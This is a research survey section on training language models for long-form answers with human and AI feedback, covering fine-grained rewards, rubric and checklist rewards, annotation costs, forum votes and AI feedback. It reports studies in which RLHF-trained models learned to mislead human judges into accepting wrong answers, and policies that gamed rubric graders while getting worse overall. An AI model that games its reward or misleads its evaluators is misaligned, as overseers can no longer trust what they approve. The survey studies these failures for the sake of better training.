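*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of whether the answers people approve of are better. The researchers used questions about long passages and programming problems, all with known correct answers. They trained small language models with PPO, using rewards that imitated human judgment. They then gave people three minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a question was correct, and ten minutes to judge a program.

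Judges approved the models' outputs more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Judges also accepted wrong outputs more often. Nobody had trained the models to mislead, but they earned reward for outputs that looked right, and on hard tasks it was apparently easier to make outputs look right than to make them correct.

The judges spent at least as much time on outputs from the trained models as on those from the starting models, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Nor was it caused by a few careless people, since most judges made more mistakes with the trained models. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is the best evidence for including separate factuality checks in training, but rewarding correctness this way requires questions with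 known answers.

Wen and colleagues didn't vary how much time or skill the judges had. More time ought to help, since the correct answers for the reading task came from people who had no time limit. The judges had three minutes to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which is more pressure than WebGPT's contractors faced. But even without a time limit, an annotator could have similar trouble checking a long answer on an unfamiliar subject.

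### Critiques written by a model

More time doesn't guarantee that people will find a flaw. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in paragraph-length summaries of a passage. Writers had deliberately put a hard-to-notice flaw in some of the summaries. The annotators had no time limit and were told to be thorough, but working alone they found the planted flaw only 27% of the time.

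The researchers had also trained a language model to write critiques. When annotators could read eight of these before writing their own, they found the planted fault 45% of the time. Across all summaries, they found about 50% more faults than without the critiques. On summaries written by a model, they found something wrong in 78% of cases instead of 54%, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

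A persuasive critic could make annotators accept faults that aren't there. To check, the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge the annotators' critiques. These writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when annotators had help and 73% when they had none, so the extra faults were about as genuine as the others. However, most of the extra faults were minor, and the largest increase was in complaints about missing content rather than false statements.

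Two results limit what this means for reward models. The researchers first gave critiques to people comparing two answers, which is the judgment a reward model learns from, but found this harder to work with and switched to fault-finding. They also found signs that their models could recognise flawed answers without being able to explain the flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between recognising and explaining flaws did not clearly shrink.

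OpenAI researchers later trained critic models to find bugs in code. Wen and colleagues list that work among methods for helping human judges, and observe that most such methods have never been tested on subtle, misleading errors. They name Saunders and colleagues' experiment as the exception.

### Accurate citations, one-sided answer

Suppose someone asks whether a herbal tea helps people sleep. Of ten equally good trials, three found a benefit and seven found none. One answer says yes, then describes and accurately quotes the three trials that found a benefit. Another says probably not, because most trials found no benefit, and quotes one trial of each kind.

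A WebGPT contractor who checks the first answer finds trustworthy sources, a quotation behind every claim and a clear reply to the question. The procedure doesn't require the contractor to search for trials that the answer left out. The second answer is better, but neither of its quotations shows that *most* trials found no benefit, so its most important sentence is unsupported unless the model finds a review that counts them. Contractors who put support first would pick the one-sided answer, and GopherCite's rules would require raters to pick it. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that brief quotations often can't support claims about how many studies report something, or claims that something doesn't exist.

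Best-of-n selection can make this worse without any intent to mislead. Suppose each attempt finds three of the ten trials at random. There are 120 possible sets of three, and only one contains all the successful trials, so a single attempt gives the fully one-sided answer 0.8% of the time. Now suppose the reward model gives that answer the highest score, because it is direct and agrees with what the question suggests. With 64 attempts, the chance that at least one is fully one-sided, and therefore wins, is

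1 − (119/120)^64 ≈ 41%.

The assumption about the score is plausible for WebGPT, which usually accepted a question's premises. Nakano and colleagues saw this as an early sign of cherry-picking and expected more capable models to cherry-pick more.

Checking each statement separately wouldn't catch the problem, since everything the answer says about the three trials is true. A specialist who knows the research would notice the omission. A model that writes critiques might notice too, but only if it can search for other trials. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a framework for auditing AI research tools, includes an automatic test for debate questions that counts an answer as one-sided unless it contains statements both for and against. The first answer about the tea would fail this test. Adding one sentence about an unsuccessful trial would let it pass, but readers would still be misled.

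Both teams proposed debate as a remedy, with one model presenting evidence for a claim, another presenting evidence against it, and a person judging between them. Here the opponent would only have to quote some of the seven unsuccessful trials. Debate also helps with claims that no quotation can support. For example, the judge could accept that no US president was ever an AI researcher if the opponent tries and fails to name one.

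Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts, and Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Neither team tested debate on long answers, and the evidence comes mostly from reading-comprehension questions with one correct answer. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, judges read a similar kind of argument with no opponent to challenge it, which may be part of why they accepted wrong answers. But no single passage settles a question about ten conflicting trials. The opponent has to find the missing trials, and the judge still has to decide what seven failures and three successes show overall.

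## One overall preference or several separate judgments

An overall comparison doesn't record why the annotator preferred an answer, for example because it was clearer or because it made fewer false claims. Researchers who want that information ask for separate judgments.

An overall verdict is one judgment of a whole answer, such as a preference or a score. Error labels mark the parts of an answer that have a particular fault. A rubric lists criteria for answers to a question, and a grader decides whether an answer meets each one.

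*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the first two with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. In the paper's example, a language model replies that water takes longer to boil there because it boils at a lower temperature. Water does boil at a lower temperature there, but the model's answer to the question is wrong. The table adds a hypothetical rubric with three criteria.

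| Kind of judgment | What it records about this answer |
| --- | --- |
| Overall verdict | A low score (−0.35 in the example) |
| Error labels | The first sentence is relevant but false, the second is relevant and true, and nothing is missing |
| Rubric | Meets "boils at a lower temperature", but fails "boils sooner" and "gives lower air pressure as the cause" |

The error labels show where the mistake is, which the overall verdict does not, but in this example the answer is labeled complete even though it never mentions air pressure. The rubric catches that omission because its author anticipated it. If the answer had also claimed that salt makes water boil sooner, none of the rubric's three criteria would have caught the error.

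### Is an overall score meaningful?

Xu and colleagues argue that an overall score for a long answer is not meaningful, because some qualities, such as completeness and conciseness, conflict, and their experts weighed them differently. They recommend measuring factuality, completeness and other qualities separately.

They also argue that separate qualities are easier to measure, but their evidence is weak. QAFactEval is an automatic measure that checks an answer against source documents. On 149 pairs that people had compared for factual accuracy, it picked the more accurate answer 69% of the time. A reward model trained on overall preferences did so 65% of the time with the same kind of documents, a difference of about six pairs. QAFactEval matched people's overall preferences only 50% to 54% of the time, so those preferences must have depended on much more than factual support.

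One argument for collecting overall judgments is that someone has to weigh the qualities against each other anyway, because best-of-n selection must pick one answer and reinforcement learning needs a single reward value. If annotators don't do the weighing, developers do it when they choose a formula for combining the separate scores.

| | Short answer | Complete answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support | 1.0 | 0.8 |
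| Completeness | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Score if support counts for 80% and completeness for 20% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Score if each counts for 50% | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The ranking reverses even though the ratings stay the same. The short answer wins whenever support has more than five-sevenths (about 71%) of the weight. Separate ratings therefore don't settle which answer is better, but people who accept all four ratings can see that they disagree only about the weights. Developers can also learn the weights from people's overall choices, as Jahan and colleagues did with their nine-feature model.

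Another argument is that people's judgments may not follow any weighted sum. Suppose one answer scores 1 for completeness and 0 for clarity, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. With weights that add up to 1, the third answer always totals 0.45, and one of the others always totals at least 0.5. No weighting puts the balanced answer first, although most readers would probably prefer it to one they can't understand or one that tells them nothing. Multiplying the two ratings would fix this case, but a person choosing between the answers doesn't need a formula, and can also consider faults nobody listed, such as a patronising tone.

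### Separate rewards for separate errors

Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their dataset, QA-Feedback, contains ambiguous factual questions, such as when the French joined the American Revolution. France was secretly sending supplies years before it signed an alliance in 1778, so a good answer has to explain both. Each question comes with passages containing the relevant facts. The human answers average about 65 words, which is short for this task. The dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

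The researchers fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 of the human answers. Workers then marked errors in the model's answers to the remaining questions, and the researchers trained three reward models to predict the workers' labels.

| Type of error | Level of detail | Reward | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 for no error, −1 for an error | 0.3 |
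| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 for no error, −1 for an error | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A score learned from comparisons | 0.3 |

The researchers chose these levels after two workers labelled the same 300 answers. The workers seldom marked the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence or part of a sentence contained an error. For missing information, the researchers turned the workers' labels into comparisons and trained the reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. This system therefore still uses comparisons, but each concerns only one quality.

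Each reward arrives at the last token of the text that it judges. The total reward at token t is

r_t = Σ w_k R_k − β log(π(t) / π₀(t)),

where the sum covers every piece of text that ends at that token, R_k is the reward for error type k, and w_k is its weight. The last term is the KL penalty, with π(t) and π₀(t) as the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the token.

In the boiling-water example, ignoring the KL penalty, the false first sentence scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, the true second sentence scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and completeness adds 0.3. The total is 0.9 even though the answer is wrong, because relevance and a true explanation outweigh the false claim. Correcting the first sentence would raise the total to 1.9, so training still favors the correction. The policy also receives the penalty at the false sentence, while a preference-trained reward model gives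 one score at the end.

For the comparison, the same workers judged pairs drawn from four answers to each question. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on these preferences and used it with PPO to train another copy of the same starting model.

Workers checked answers to 200 test questions. The policy trained with separate rewards made fewer factual errors than the preference-trained policy, and its answers were less often irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. The preference-trained policy made fewer factual errors than the starting model, but its answers were more often irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.

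When workers judged overall quality, separate rewards won 30.5% of comparisons (61), lost 24.5% (49) and tied 45%. The difference between wins and losses could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that separate rewards reduced particular errors is stronger than the evidence that people preferred the results.

The automatic results on the full test set show the same pattern. The first two columns give the share of text in which the reward models found no error, and the third gives the average completeness score.

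| Training | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | ROUGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 human answers (starting model) | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| All the human training answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Starting model plus preference reward | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Starting model plus separate rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

This test favours the separate rewards because the reward models that graded the answers were also used to train the winning policy. The human evaluation doesn't have that problem.

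The preference reward model was also a weak baseline. It predicted the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model ranked 70.9% of its comparisons correctly. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific fault, and their workers did agree more often about separate errors than about overall preferences. But the two models were tested on different pairs, and training with a more accurate preference model might have produced a better policy.

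### What the weights change

Wu and colleagues trained three policies that differed only in the weight on relevance.

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.6 |

Halving the weight on the relevance reward made the answers almost 50% longer. They scored higher on completeness and accuracy but lower on relevance, probably because the relevance reward discourages background information, much of which the policy copies from the passages and therefore gets right. A developer could adjust the weights to give some users brief answers and others detailed ones.

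The rewards also competed during training. Relevance rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and later recovered. Removing the relevance reward raised the average answer length from 102 to 179, as the policy copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual reward, the policy gave short, direct answers, ignored the passages and invented facts. Without the completeness reward, its answers were concise and accurate but left out relevant information.

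### Rewards from rubrics

Wu and colleagues needed people to mark errors before they could train their reward models. A general-purpose language model can instead grade answers against a rubric of written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote a separate rubric for each question after reading a reference answer. They labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. For each criterion j, a language model gives a grade c_j of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is

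(Σ w_j c_j) / (Σ w_j).

If "boils sooner" is essential and the other two boiling-water criteria are important, the flawed answer earns 0.7 / (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7), or 0.29. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by instead giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, so that the separate criteria informed a single judgment.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO and tested on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which grades health advice using rubrics written by doctors. All rubric results in this table use the single rating.

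| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating after reading a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rating with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer accounted for much of the gain over a plain rating. The exact weights mattered less than the choice of criteria. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

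HealthBench grades with rubrics, which probably favours policies trained on rubrics. The experiment also didn't include a reward model trained on human preferences, so it can't show that rubrics are better than one.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklist scoring with reward models for general instructions. A language model wrote a checklist for each instruction after seeing several responses of varying quality and considering how they could fail. Another copy of the model scored responses on each item, and short programs checked requirements such as the presence of a particular word. The researchers used the weighted average of the item scores to choose the better response in each pair, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those choices with DPO. They repeated the training with choices made by two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

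| Source of the choices | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The title is stronger than these results support. Checklists were the only method that improved the model on every test, including a fifth test on which both reward models lowered the average score. But InFoBench and FollowBench measure whether a response meets a list of requirements, which is what checklists reward. Skywork came first on both tests of general chat, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. None of the tests focuses on long answers with references.

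### Who writes the criteria

A language model can write a rubric in seconds, but the rubric may be poor. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' data asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence stating that ethanol dissolves it better. The model turned that answer into seven criteria, including one that requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" copied from the question.

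A reward model can be less accurate with a bad rubric than with none. *C2* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% when it also wrote its own rubrics. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, argue that a single generic evaluator overlooks some qualities people care about. They prompt a language model to write criteria from several roles, then merge the results. The merged rubrics predicted preferences better than rubrics from a single role. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview wrote separate rubrics and a third model combined them.

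Human comparisons can also teach a model which criteria to write. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* trained a model to write rubrics using two rewards. A rubric earned +1 if it scored the report experts preferred above the other one, and −1 if it didn't. The second reward was a rating of the rubric's quality by another language model. The paper then tested the trained model on about 570 new pairs.

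Its rubrics matched the experts' choice 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics from GPT-5, which had no such training, and 59.9% for GPT-5 comparing the reports without a rubric. A fixed set of general criteria written by people matched it 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing.

The learned rubrics also worked better as rewards. A research system trained with them scored 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of long reports, compared with 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics, 42.9 with the general criteria and 41.8 without this training. Language models graded that test, so the gain still needs to be checked with human graders. The method needs only overall choices from annotators, but it gives the policy separate criteria to optimize.

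### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can't cover every fault that a policy will develop. Shao and colleagues therefore kept adding criteria while they trained DR Tulu, their deep research model. Before training, GPT-4.1 wrote initial criteria for most questions from web search results. At each training step, the policy wrote several answers to a question. GPT-4.1 read the answers, the searches behind them and the existing criteria, then proposed new criteria that separated the good answers from the bad ones.

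Some new criteria reward useful information that the policy has just found. Others penalise bad behaviour, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. When the researchers trained a model on one request for a survey paper, some of its answers unexpectedly contained Python code. GPT-4.1 added criteria against irrelevant code, and such answers became less common.

A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion. The rubric score is

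(Σ w_k × grade_k) / (sum of the positive weights),

where criteria for faults have negative weights. Smaller rewards for format, searching and citations are added to this score.

To limit the number of criteria, the researchers keep all the initial ones but only the added ones whose grades vary most. If four answers get 1, 1, 1 and 1 on an added criterion, its standard deviation is 0 and they drop it. Grades of 1, 0, 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.5. Choosing criteria by variation suits GRPO, but they lose a criterion against copying once the policy stops copying, and GPT-4.1 then has to detect the habit if it returns.

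Shao and colleagues compared fixed rubrics in training runs of 500 steps, starting from a model that averaged 54.7 on four long-form tests. Using one general rubric for every question barely changed the average, to 54.8. Rubrics that a language model wrote from memory for each question raised it to 55.6, and rubrics based on a search raised it to 56.7. In longer runs, adding criteria during training improved the average on three of the tests by up to 2 points. Most of DR Tulu's improvement therefore doesn't depend on changing the criteria during training.

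The method also worked without a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote and graded the criteria, 1,000 steps of training raised the average by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. Shao and colleagues suspect that some policies learned the training grader's preferences, because higher rewards in training didn't always lead to higher test scores. They did not compare their rubrics with a reward model trained on human preferences.

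### Gaming a rubric

A policy can exploit a rubric in two ways. It can get credit from the grader for a criterion it hasn't met, or it can meet the criteria while getting worse in ways they don't cover. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then checked the grades.

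With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Among the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met since the last check, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, this share stayed between 15% and 28%.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of the rejected cases, an answer met only part of a criterion, for example by giving one of two required facts. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related topic or idea in place of the specific claim.

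Even with better grading, training improved answers by the rubrics but made them worse overall, as judged by a panel of models. On medical questions, the panel preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. When the same panel judged overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

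The makeup of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the balance of criteria would prevent this.

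This is strong evidence for keeping an overall judgment alongside a rubric, because the overall judgment revealed damage that the rubric score did not reflect. However, the overall judgments came from language models rather than people, and the researchers trained each version only once.

The researchers found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to produce those same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In every run, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, while the training reward kept rising to the end. Because the panel's score comes from the same rubric, this signal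 can't reveal faults the rubric doesn't cover.

Simple additions to a rubric can stop some forms of gaming. In early experiments for the checklist study, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary material and in a suitable style.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't keep optimising against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave graders known biases and could then identify when a policy began to exploit each one.

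## What human judgments cost and what can replace them

A person needs minutes to compare two long answers, while a language model can grade one in seconds. Nakano and colleagues report that each WebGPT comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so the project's 21,548 comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours. Its 6,209 demonstrations, at 15 minutes each, took another 1,550 hours. One person working full time would need about two and a half years to do all of it.

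The table compares these figures with those of two other projects. The WebGPT costs are based on $16.50 an hour, the rate Wu and colleagues paid their workers.

| Task | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT comparison, with references to check | 10 minutes | $2.75 (assumed rate) |
| WebGPT demonstration | 15 minutes | $4.13 (assumed rate) |
| Wu and colleagues' six comparisons among four short answers | 6 minutes | $1.65 |
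| Xu and colleagues' expert comparison, with a written explanation | 15 to 30 minutes | $3.25 |

Wu and colleagues' workers compared all six pairs of four answers in about six minutes, or about a minute per pair. The answers were short, the relevant passages came with the question, and each answer appeared in three of the pairs. The six verdicts contain less information than six separate comparisons would, because ranking the four answers settles every pair. Marking the errors in a single answer also took about six minutes.

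The expert judgments were cheap because the experts earned little. Xu and colleagues paid $845 for 260 judgments, which works out at $6.50 to $13 an hour, less than Wu and colleagues' workers received. At $16.50 an hour, the same judgments would have cost between about $1,070 and $2,150.

### What more data buys

WebGPT trained reward models on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of its comparisons. Each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, so each gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before. Going from 16,000 comparisons to 32,000 would take about 2,700 hours and $44,000, and the next doubling would take about 5,300 hours and $88,000.

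In general, raising accuracy by g points from a starting set of M comparisons requires

M × (2^(g/1.8) − 1)

new ones. For 10 points from 16,000, that is about 740,000 comparisons, or $2 million. The trend may not hold that far, because nobody at WebGPT tested it beyond the data they had.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a less favourable estimate. For conversations with a chatbot, the accuracy of a reward model with P parameters and D comparisons was roughly

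0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000).

With natural logarithms, doubling the comparisons adds only 1 point, and doubling the model's size adds half a point. The same researchers found no such simple pattern on comparisons of summaries, so neither estimate can safely be applied to a new task.

Money can also go into demonstrations. Doubling WebGPT's demonstrations raised the average score of the policy's answers by about 0.13, enough for the new answers to win 53% of comparisons with the old ones. A doubling would take 1,550 hours, or about $26,000. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.75, and that selection relied on about 2,700 hours of comparisons. The comparisons therefore raised the score roughly three times as much per hour of human work. This ratio somewhat overstates their advantage because it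 uses the average return on the whole set, while further comparisons would add less. It also leaves out the computation for best-of-64 selection, which is 64 times as much for every question.

### Better answers take longer to judge

When a policy is weak, one of its two answers may be off topic, and an annotator can reject it quickly. Once both answers are relevant and fluent, the annotator has to check individual claims. Answers also get longer. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) report in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* that WebGPT's preferred answers averaged 137 words and the rejected ones 127. At 240 words a minute, two 3,000-word research reports would take 25 minutes just to read. None of the projects in the table compared annotation times for weak and strong systems, so they don't show how large the slowdown is.

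Evaluation gets more expensive too, because small improvements are hard to detect. If people prefer a new system's answers with probability ½ + d, then about

1/d²

comparisons are needed before that preference stands out from chance by two standard errors. A 60% preference needs about 100 comparisons, or 17 hours at WebGPT's pace. A 55% preference needs 400, and a 52% preference needs 2,500, or more than 400 hours.

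### Votes from forums

Forum users judge answers without pay. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses their votes to form 385,000 comparisons from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that SHP counts a comment as preferred if it has a higher score than another comment on the same post despite appearing later. An earlier comment has had longer to collect votes, so its higher score might reflect only the extra time.

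The rule can't remove the other reasons why people vote. Xu and colleagues' experts chose the human answer with more votes only 62.4% of the time. *Data Checklist* (2024) reports that the lengths of two SHP comments partly predict which one won.

Training on such votes can make a model worse. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on preferences from several sources. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then used DPO to train it on the comparisons. A language-model judge rated all three models lower on general requests for help after training on SHP than before.

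Part of the damage probably came from imitating forum comments, which don't read like an assistant's replies. A developer who used the votes only to train a reward model would avoid that problem. But filtering the comments by topic and score didn't close the gap with better human data, and Banerjee and colleagues suspect the votes themselves are the main weakness.

The choice of forum makes a large difference. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, then tested how well each version predicted the votes of Chatbot Arena's users. The version trained on Stack Exchange, where people ask technical and professional questions, was 62.8% accurate, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit, which is also the source of ELI5's votes.

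The researchers, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more data, the models became steadily better at rejecting responses that contained planted errors or missed the question, but not at predicting people's overall preferences.

The same training run shows that a very large dataset can reduce a reward model's bias toward longer answers. Early on, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which users had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. As training continued, its accuracy slowly rose on the pairs where users preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others. Singhal and colleagues' reward model, which relied heavily on length, was trained on only 19,600 comparisons.

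Votes were most useful as preparation for a smaller set of careful comparisons. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, corrected for length and formatting.

| Comparisons used in the final stage | Arena users' preferences, without and with votes first | Inserted factual errors, without and with votes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7,000 from trained annotators | 63.3% and 64.9% | 78.3% and 82.2% |
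| 800,000 from an existing collection | 66.2% and 66.8% | 82.2% and 82.6% |

Forum votes combined with 7,000 careful comparisons were as good for spotting factual errors as 800,000 comparisons without the votes, but they were not as good for predicting what people prefer.

### Pairs with a known winner

Another way to avoid paying for human judgments is to construct pairs of answers in which one should be better. Rosset and colleagues did this for long-form questions, starting from 905,000 Stack Exchange posts. They call their rules for constructing the pairs axioms.

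| Principle | Answer that should win | Answer that should lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness | One with more votes | One with fewer votes |
| Relevance | Any answer to the question | An answer to a related question |
| Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer using retrieved passages | ChatGPT's answer from memory |
| Truthfulness | An answer using retrieved passages | The same answer with believable false claims inserted |
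| Relevant evidence | An answer based on relevant passages | An answer based on irrelevant passages |
| Thoroughness | A language model's combination of the two top-voted answers | An answer with fewer votes than either |

Annotators still judged samples of each kind of pair, and the researchers dropped any kind in which they preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time. The relevance pairs resemble Singhal and colleagues' mismatched answers, but here the wrong answer came from a related question and was often popular.

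The training loss differs from the usual one. For a pair with scores r_win and r_lose, it is

max(0, λ − (r_win − r_lose)),

which falls to zero once the gap reaches the margin λ. For forum answers, λ is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes. An answer with 100 votes must therefore outscore one with 10 votes by 1 point, but an answer with 20 votes needs a lead of only 0.3. Pairs written by a language model have no votes, so the researchers set their margin at 0.25.

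They then tested the models on 17,622 WebGPT comparisons, none of which they had used in training.

| Predictor | Parameters | Agreement with WebGPT's contractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer answer | none | 56.7% |
| Votes alone | 220 million | 51.1% |
| Votes and relevance | 220 million | 55.7% |
| All six principles | 220 million | 58.1% |
| All six principles | 7 billion | 59.9% |
| All six principles, with margins from GPT-4's scores | 7 billion | 61.3% |

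The model trained on votes alone was barely better than guessing. All the votes were on answers written by people, and they apparently did little to predict which of two answers from a language model people would choose. Most of the improvement over guessing came from the other principles. Xu and colleagues' predictors, which learned from WebGPT's own comparisons, reached 59% to 61% accuracy. Constructed pairs thus replaced thousands of human comparisons with no clear loss of accuracy, although neither approach did much better than picking the longer answer.

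On 500 harder questions that called for research and analysis, at least three annotators compared each pair of answers from various language models. The small model with all six principles agreed with the majority 66.8% of the time. The version trained on votes alone agreed 38.3% of the time, worse than chance, because it gave low scores to the kind of answer that language models write and people liked. GPT-4 agreed 65.4% of the time but declared ties 8.9% of the time. If the 65.4% figure counts ties as failures, giving half credit for them would put GPT-4 ahead.

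Constructed pairs can teach only the faults that someone thought to construct, and rubrics have the same weakness. The faults also have to resemble real ones. Adding the truthfulness pairs to the first three kinds lowered the small model's agreement with WebGPT's contractors from 57.6% to 55.4%, possibly because an answer in which every claim has been corrupted is too unlike an ordinary answer with one mistake. Rosset and colleagues did not train a policy with their preference model.

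### Verdicts from a language model

AI feedback replaces the human annotator with a language model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* by Lee and colleagues (2023), an early comparison of human and AI feedback, used equal numbers of labels from each. Banerjee and colleagues argue that equal spending is the fairer test, because AI labels are much cheaper. They estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its workers. A pair both written and judged by language models cost about 1 cent for general requests and 2 cents for summaries. For $100, a developer could get 76 human pairs or about 9,800 AI pairs.

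AI data gave better results than human comparisons at every budget tested up to $1,000. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the results levelled off or got worse. Human comparisons needed a budget of $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, to catch up. With that budget, they beat the best AI result for two of the three models on general requests, but for none of the three on summaries.

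Training on a small amount of human data could make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of its comparisons with reference summaries before any training, 20% after training on 230 human-judged pairs, and 42% after 6,000. Splitting a $13,000 budget between human and AI data didn't help either. One Llama model won 72% with the best AI data and 59% with human data, but only 52% to 56% with mixtures.

These results are tilted towards AI feedback in two ways. A language model judged success, although on 50 comparisons per task it agreed with each of two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The price of an AI label also covers only the cost of running the models. Two other factors could make AI feedback look worse than it is. A single small model wrote all the AI responses, and a stronger one might raise the level at which the gains stop. Human labels for long answers would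 also cost about twice what Banerjee and colleagues assumed if each comparison took 10 minutes, as in WebGPT.

Asking an AI model to compare two answers directly can work poorly when the answers are based on long documents. In *LongReward*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) had people judge 464 pairs of such answers. GLM-4, a large language model, agreed with the human choice 57.1% of the time when it read the document and compared the two answers. A reward model that never saw the document agreed slightly more often, at 58.3%.

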